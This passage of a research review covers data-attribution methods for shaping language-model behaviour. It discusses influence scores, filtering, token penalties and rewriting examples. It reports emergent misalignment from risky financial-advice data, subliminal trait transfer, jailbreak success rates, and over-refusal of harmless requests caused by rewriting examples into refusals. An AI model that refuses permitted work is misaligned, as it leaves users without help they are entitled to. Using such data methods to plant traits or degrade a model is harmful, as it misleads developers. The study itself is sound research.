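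Most of the early advantage came from the induction heads and the components that support them. After 30 million words, copying just these parts into an untrained model gave 79% of the benefit. Building them by hand, without copying any weights, gave all of it. The advantage shrank once the ordinary models had formed their own induction heads.

Fittschen and colleagues also tried training first on an artificial language of brackets. This produced no induction heads and gave a smaller early advantage, but it still lowered perplexity by 3% after 300 million words. So the data that best promote induction heads may not be the best preparation for a long training run.

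Too much synthetic repetition can make the final model worse. The 0.13B model that Sabry and Belz trained with repeated sequences had a perplexity of 25.8 on ordinary text, compared with 21.8 for a model trained with the same compute on natural text alone. At 1B, the figures were 14.9 and 14.1. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that part of this gap may come from training on less natural text.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues found a small benefit that lasted. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, but one started with 1.2 billion tokens of text chosen for induction. Its final perplexity was 12.503, 0.4% lower than the other model's 12.558. In three pairs of shorter runs, the reduction after 3 billion tokens was 1.0% to 1.6%. The advantage therefore shrank, but it held steady over the last quarter of the long run. With only one long run of each kind, a difference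 this small could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether choosing repetitive text by a simpler method would have worked as well.

### Larger models and other mechanisms

Chen, Luo and Pan also computed influence scores for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The calculation for the 7B model took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 11.6 for Pythia-14M. The highest-scoring texts included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures, and lists of search terms that repeat one phrase with small changes. The researchers suggest that larger models learn induction from more abstract repetition, in which the structure recurs but the words vary. However, they showed only a few examples and did not retrain these models. OLMo's different training corpus could also explain the contrast with Pythia.

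Induction heads are an unusually easy case. Researchers know what the heads do, can test them with random tokens, and can write a script to generate the pattern they continue. Behaviours such as refusing a harmful request have no equally simple test or template. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, approximated the refusals of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an explicit rule based on interpretable features, then traced the rule's parts to 200 fine-tuning examples. Individual examples often affected several features at once, and some had their largest effect on a feature they were not meant to change. New data based on such examples could have the same side effects.

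Another option is to control the generator through its internal components. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) identify circuits linked to how learnable, challenging or well aligned an example is, and steer them while the model writes new questions. They then choose which kind of question to use at each stage of training. They report more varied data than prompting alone produced, and better results on multiple-choice questions. This method needs no fixed template, but it depends on finding circuits that control the right properties.

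## Should influential examples be reweighted, removed or rewritten?

A developer can change the influential examples already in the training data instead of generating new text. The simplest changes are to give an example more weight or to delete it, and influence scores estimate the effects of exactly these changes. A developer can also rewrite an example so that the model learns something else from it.

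Deletion has worked in several experiments, including one in which Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for grammatical rules. It is harder for someone fine-tuning an existing model, because the model may already have learned the behaviour.

### Deleting the data behind ordinary behaviours

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 shows after fine-tuning. They started from a checkpoint that had been through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To reduce the compute needed for repeated retraining, they trained only a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data.

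The behaviours were using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had an AI judge score the answers. They then ranked the training documents in four ways:

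- **EK-FAC** estimated each document's influence on the behaviour.
- **A probe** looked for internal activity typical of answers that show the behaviour.
- **An activation method**, adapted from Goodfire's, compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on the document and on the test questions.
- **An AI judge** read each document and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour.

Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, so the model scored low on the other behaviours too. For two-sided answers, they also deleted documents in steps, following the AI judge's ranking, but the behaviour declined no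 faster than with random deletion.

Poor rankings could explain these failures, so a further experiment tested the same methods on a problem with a known cause. The training data combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture produced emergent misalignment, meaning that the model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to finance. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

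| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The AI judge and the probe worked well here, so bad rankings alone probably don't explain their failures on ordinary behaviours. This test was easier, though, because risky financial advice is easy to recognise. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which is about one standard error with 800 answers per model. Its failure on ordinary behaviours is therefore weaker evidence than the judge's or the probe's that those behaviours can't be filtered.

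The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment about twice as much. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some pieces of bad advice have much more effect than others.

### Why deletion changed so little

Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of these behaviours, so they may not have come from a small set of documents that Rosser and Lee could delete. But bold text and validating feelings were less common after this training, and refusal did not increase.

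They suspect that mid-training had already taught the model most of these behaviours. To test this, they took answers from OLMo's published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, its continuations were similar to the fine-tuned model's. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

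Their own fine-tuning mainly made the model act as an assistant more consistently, raising the share of usable assistant answers from 14.5% to 49%. A behaviour score can therefore rise just because the model acts as an assistant more often.

Refusal was the clearest success because removing the top-ranked documents reduced it and adding the top quarter to the coding problems brought it back. Validating feelings is harder to explain, since fine-tuning seems to have taught this behaviour but filtering did not remove it.

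*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists other possible reasons for such failures (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). A filter may miss very mild versions of a trait. Training a model on text from another model with the same initial parameters can also transfer traits that the text doesn't visibly contain, an effect called subliminal learning. Or fine-tuning may select a persona that the model has already learned, which brings in the persona's other traits. Rosser and Lee favour an explanation like the last one, but they say it needs further testing.

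### Objections to the filtering study

In a comment on the study, the safety researcher Kyle O'Brien said that much of OLMo's mid-training data seems to resemble its fine-tuning data. If so, the model has already trained on examples similar to any removed from the fine-tuning set. The team agreed and said this was why they had rerun some experiments from a checkpoint before mid-training.

That checkpoint needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially when it removed the top 10% of documents for validating feelings. This supports the objection, but the rerun covered only two behaviours.

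Another dispute was over whether removing bold text from the training data makes the model use it less. Rosser and Lee report that they removed every bold marker and the model still used bold just as often. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader believed the original test had changed only coding data, which doesn't match the published description.

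The replication also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study. A different set of questions could explain the gap. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and asked for the code, so the result for bold text is still uncertain.

A third reader found the title misleading. In reply, a team member agreed that the study is not relevant to filtering pretraining data.

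### Changing tokens instead of documents

Deletion can also fail because a document is too large a unit to remove. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae et al., 2025) trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most increased the probability of toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

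Ranking documents by total influence can put a harmless document above one that contains insults. In a made-up example, document A has 1,000 tokens. Ten are insults with an influence score of +5 each, and the other 990 score −0.04 each, so the total is 50 − 39.6 = 10.4. Document B has 1,000 harmless tokens that score +0.02 each, for a total of 20, and ranks above A. Deleting A would remove the insults, but also 990 useful tokens.

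Coalson and colleagues changed both the scoring and the training:

1. Subtract the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones. Features that both share, such as common words and punctuation, then tend to cancel out.
2. Score each token separately. A document's loss is a sum over its tokens, so its influence score is also a sum.
3. Find the tokens with scores in the top 1%. Give priority to documents with many such tokens and high total scores, since isolated high scores are often spurious.
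4. Select these tokens and one neighbour on each side, up to 2% of the training data.
5. Retrain with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

The new training loss is

−Σ log p (ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p (selected tokens)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token. An ordinary token has a weight of 1. With λ = 0, the selected tokens have no weight, so the model still reads them as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With λ = 1, they have a weight of −1, so training makes them less likely.

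The next table gives results for Pythia-410M. Toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion out of 25.

| Training data | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier replaced | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Selected tokens ignored | 26% | 20.8 |
| Selected tokens penalised | 9% | 21.9 |

The last two rows use the same method to choose tokens, so the difference between them comes from the penalty. Ignoring tokens also worked much better than deleting documents, but that comparison is less direct because the deletion test used a smaller model and a simpler score.

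Across the four models trained from scratch, the penalty reduced this measure of toxicity 6.8- to 10.4-fold. A second measure, the average score of each prompt's most toxic completion, fell 4.2- to 5.5-fold. These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the same classifier selected the toxic queries and scored the results. With another classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity, the share of prompts with a toxic completion fell only 2.3- to 2.8-fold.

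The penalty can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M but by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, which is more than it rose after deleting half the documents in the earlier test. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small for the larger models. Applying the penalty during further training of already trained models raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and reduced the share of prompts with a toxic completion 3.9- to 8.3-fold.

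The settings matter a great deal. On Pythia-410M, toxicity was 43% without neighbouring tokens, 9% with one on each side, and 45% with two. A wider window includes more harmless text and, because the total is capped at 2%, fewer high-scoring tokens. With λ above 1, training became unstable and the model tended to repeat tokens endlessly, probably because log p has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing its loss by making the selected tokens less likely.

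The penalised models probably still learned toxicity, but also learned to suppress it. In Pythia-1B, Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to suppress toxicity, and reversing it made the model highly toxic. Even so, penalised models were harder to manipulate through prompts. Attacks on the penalised Pythia-410M succeeded 22% of the time, compared with about 40% for the ordinary model and for one trained on human preferences.

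Matlin and colleagues think the deletion failed because of a mismatch of scale, and recommend scoring data in the same units that the developer will change. They add that nobody has shown that the method beats less compute-intensive token classifiers when the comparison includes the compute for EK-FAC. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to help label tokens for removal. It also cites earlier findings that training on less toxic text makes models less toxic, but harder to align on toxic queries.

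### One example, changed in three ways

Rewriting an example can teach a model both what not to write and what to write instead, while a penalty teaches only the first. Luo and colleagues compared rewriting, deleting and upweighting the same influential examples. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instructions and answers, and studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

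The query quantity was the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 such questions. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful examples. Each group made up 2.5% of the training data.

One of the harmful examples asks, "Is Aquaria's Luxaeterna and Shambala similar music or not something you know?" The original answer describes similarities in atmosphere and theme. The developer has three options:

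- **Double its weight.** The model trains more strongly to give this kind of answer, so abstention should become less likely.
- **Delete it.** The model no longer learns from this answer, so abstention should become more likely.
- **Rewrite the answer.** The question stays the same, but the new answer says that the premises can't be verified. The model now learns to abstain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the original answer contributes −1 to the query quantity, that the new answer would contribute +3, and that effects are additive.

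| Change | Contribution afterwards | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Double its weight | −2 | −1 |
| Delete it | 0 | +1 |
| Rewrite it to abstain | +3 | +4 |

Rewriting an example has the same effect as deleting the old answer and adding the new one, so it can have a large effect even when the old answer has little influence.

### What happened after retraining

Luo and colleagues retrained every model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. For each intervention, they also made the same change to randomly chosen examples.

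Doubling the weight of influential examples or deleting them had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Neither reliably beat making the same change to random examples. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Zhe Li and co-authors also reported poor results for influence functions on language models.

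Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

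Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. Replacing the answers with ones that agreed to help reduced abstention instead. On four tests of general ability, rewriting influential examples did not clearly harm OLMo2-1B more than rewriting random ones.

However, the models did not become better overall at deciding when to answer. In the condition where each model abstained most, overall accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the original. Precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, fell by 5 to 11 points. So the models abstained on more unanswerable questions, but also on more questions that had answers.

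Luo and colleagues argue that the effect was still targeted, because the largest gains were on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types that made up most of the influence queries. Gains were much smaller for subjective questions and questions with missing context. So the models did not start abstaining equally on everything, but they still did worse on answerable questions.

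### Why this does not validate the influence scores

As the sentence about Sydney showed, a score for the original wording can't predict the effect of rewriting, so the success of rewriting doesn't confirm the scores. The scores are supposed to predict the effects of doubling and deletion, so the weak results for those changes count against the scores.

Rewriting either the helpful or the harmful examples increased abstention, so the sign of the score was not essential. Both ends of the ranking seem to contain questions where the choice of answer matters. These examples produced more of the internal activity associated with unanswerable questions than the average training example did.

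The random control is somewhat weak because a random instruction may already have a good answer, and replacing that answer with an abstention teaches the model to decline when it shouldn't. If the question is unanswerable, the same replacement corrects the example. A stronger control would select random unanswerable questions whose original answers did not abstain, and rewrite those answers as abstentions.

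Luo and colleagues came closest to this when they used a probe to choose training examples for OLMo2-1B that resembled unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers in these examples to abstain had much less effect than doing the same to influential examples, probably because many of the original answers already abstained. When they rewrote the answers to agree to help instead, choosing examples with the probe worked about as well as choosing them by influence at first, but the probe's advantage over other methods faded during training.

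The experiments also tested selecting examples by TRAK, the gradient dot product, gradient similarity, gradient size, training loss, and the influence score without its sign. When the selected examples were rewritten to abstain, the ordinary and unsigned influence scores had the largest effects late in training. Most of the other methods did little better than random selection. This is good evidence that EK-FAC found useful examples to rewrite, but the comparison covers only the smallest model.

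It also leaves out an obvious comparison with an AI judge, which could search for unanswerable questions with confident answers. A judge was far better than EK-FAC at finding the risky financial advice.

### How rewriting changes the scores

Influence functions can estimate the effect of rewriting an example if they score both the original and the rewrite. To do this, Luo and colleagues kept the model, the query gradient and the Hessian fixed, and replaced only the gradient of the training example. Replacing an answer with an abstention moved the example's score in the helpful direction. The scores of harmful examples changed the most, and on average they became helpful.

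This matches the arithmetic of the Aquaria example, where rewriting removes a harmful contribution and adds a helpful one. It also fits the retraining results for three of the four models (all but Gemma), where rewriting harmful examples had the largest effect.

The check uses a model trained on the original answers, which could bias the comparison. The researchers used Bayesian influence functions to compare both versions across the same set of nearby models at each checkpoint. The abstaining answers had more helpful scores than the original answers throughout training.

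But the rewritten answers and the query answers are both short statements of abstention, so their gradients should be similar. The shift confirms that the rewritten answers push the model in the intended direction. It doesn't explain why rewriting influential examples works better than rewriting random ones.

For data augmentation, the most useful missing test is to keep the original examples and add the rewritten versions. Deleting the original answers had little consistent effect, so most of the benefit of rewriting probably comes from the new answers. If so, adding them might work almost as well as replacing the old ones, unless the two versions conflict.

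### Choosing the examples with a smaller model

Rewriting may also depend less on exact scores for each model. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the other three models, and rewriting those examples still usually worked much better than rewriting random ones. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples and 49.5% of their most harmful ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

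Coalson and colleagues found something similar for toxicity. Choosing tokens with a different model changed the share of prompts with a toxic completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with Llama-3.2-1B on one GPU, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and a faster implementation. In both studies, the models used the same training data, so the results don't show that the selected properties carry over to another dataset.

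### Safety refusals and their cost

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. They used 300 harmful requests as queries and replaced the influential examples' answers with refusals that mentioned safety rules. The table shows scores on three of the tests, where higher is better. WildJailbreak and HarmBench measure resistance to harmful requests, and XSTest checks for exaggerated caution.

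| Change | Examples changed | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Harmful | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Weight doubled | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deleted | Harmful | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |

Here "helpful" and "harmful" describe an example's predicted influence on refusal, not its content. Doubling the weight of helpful examples and deleting harmful ones should both have increased refusal, but neither improved the scores for harmful requests. Rewriting helpful examples raised the WildJailbreak score by 0.088 but lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute this fall to over-refusal, where the model refuses more harmless requests. Rewriting random examples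 hardly changed the XSTest score, so the choice of examples increased both the gain on WildJailbreak and the drop on XSTest.

They suggest that the 300 queries covered too broad a range of harmful requests. The standard replies may also have contributed, because if an influential example contained a harmless request, replacing its answer with a refusal would directly teach over-refusal. Rewriting only the examples where refusal is right, and adding similar harmless requests with proper answers, might reduce over-refusal, but the study did not test this. The same tools could be misused to degrade a model.
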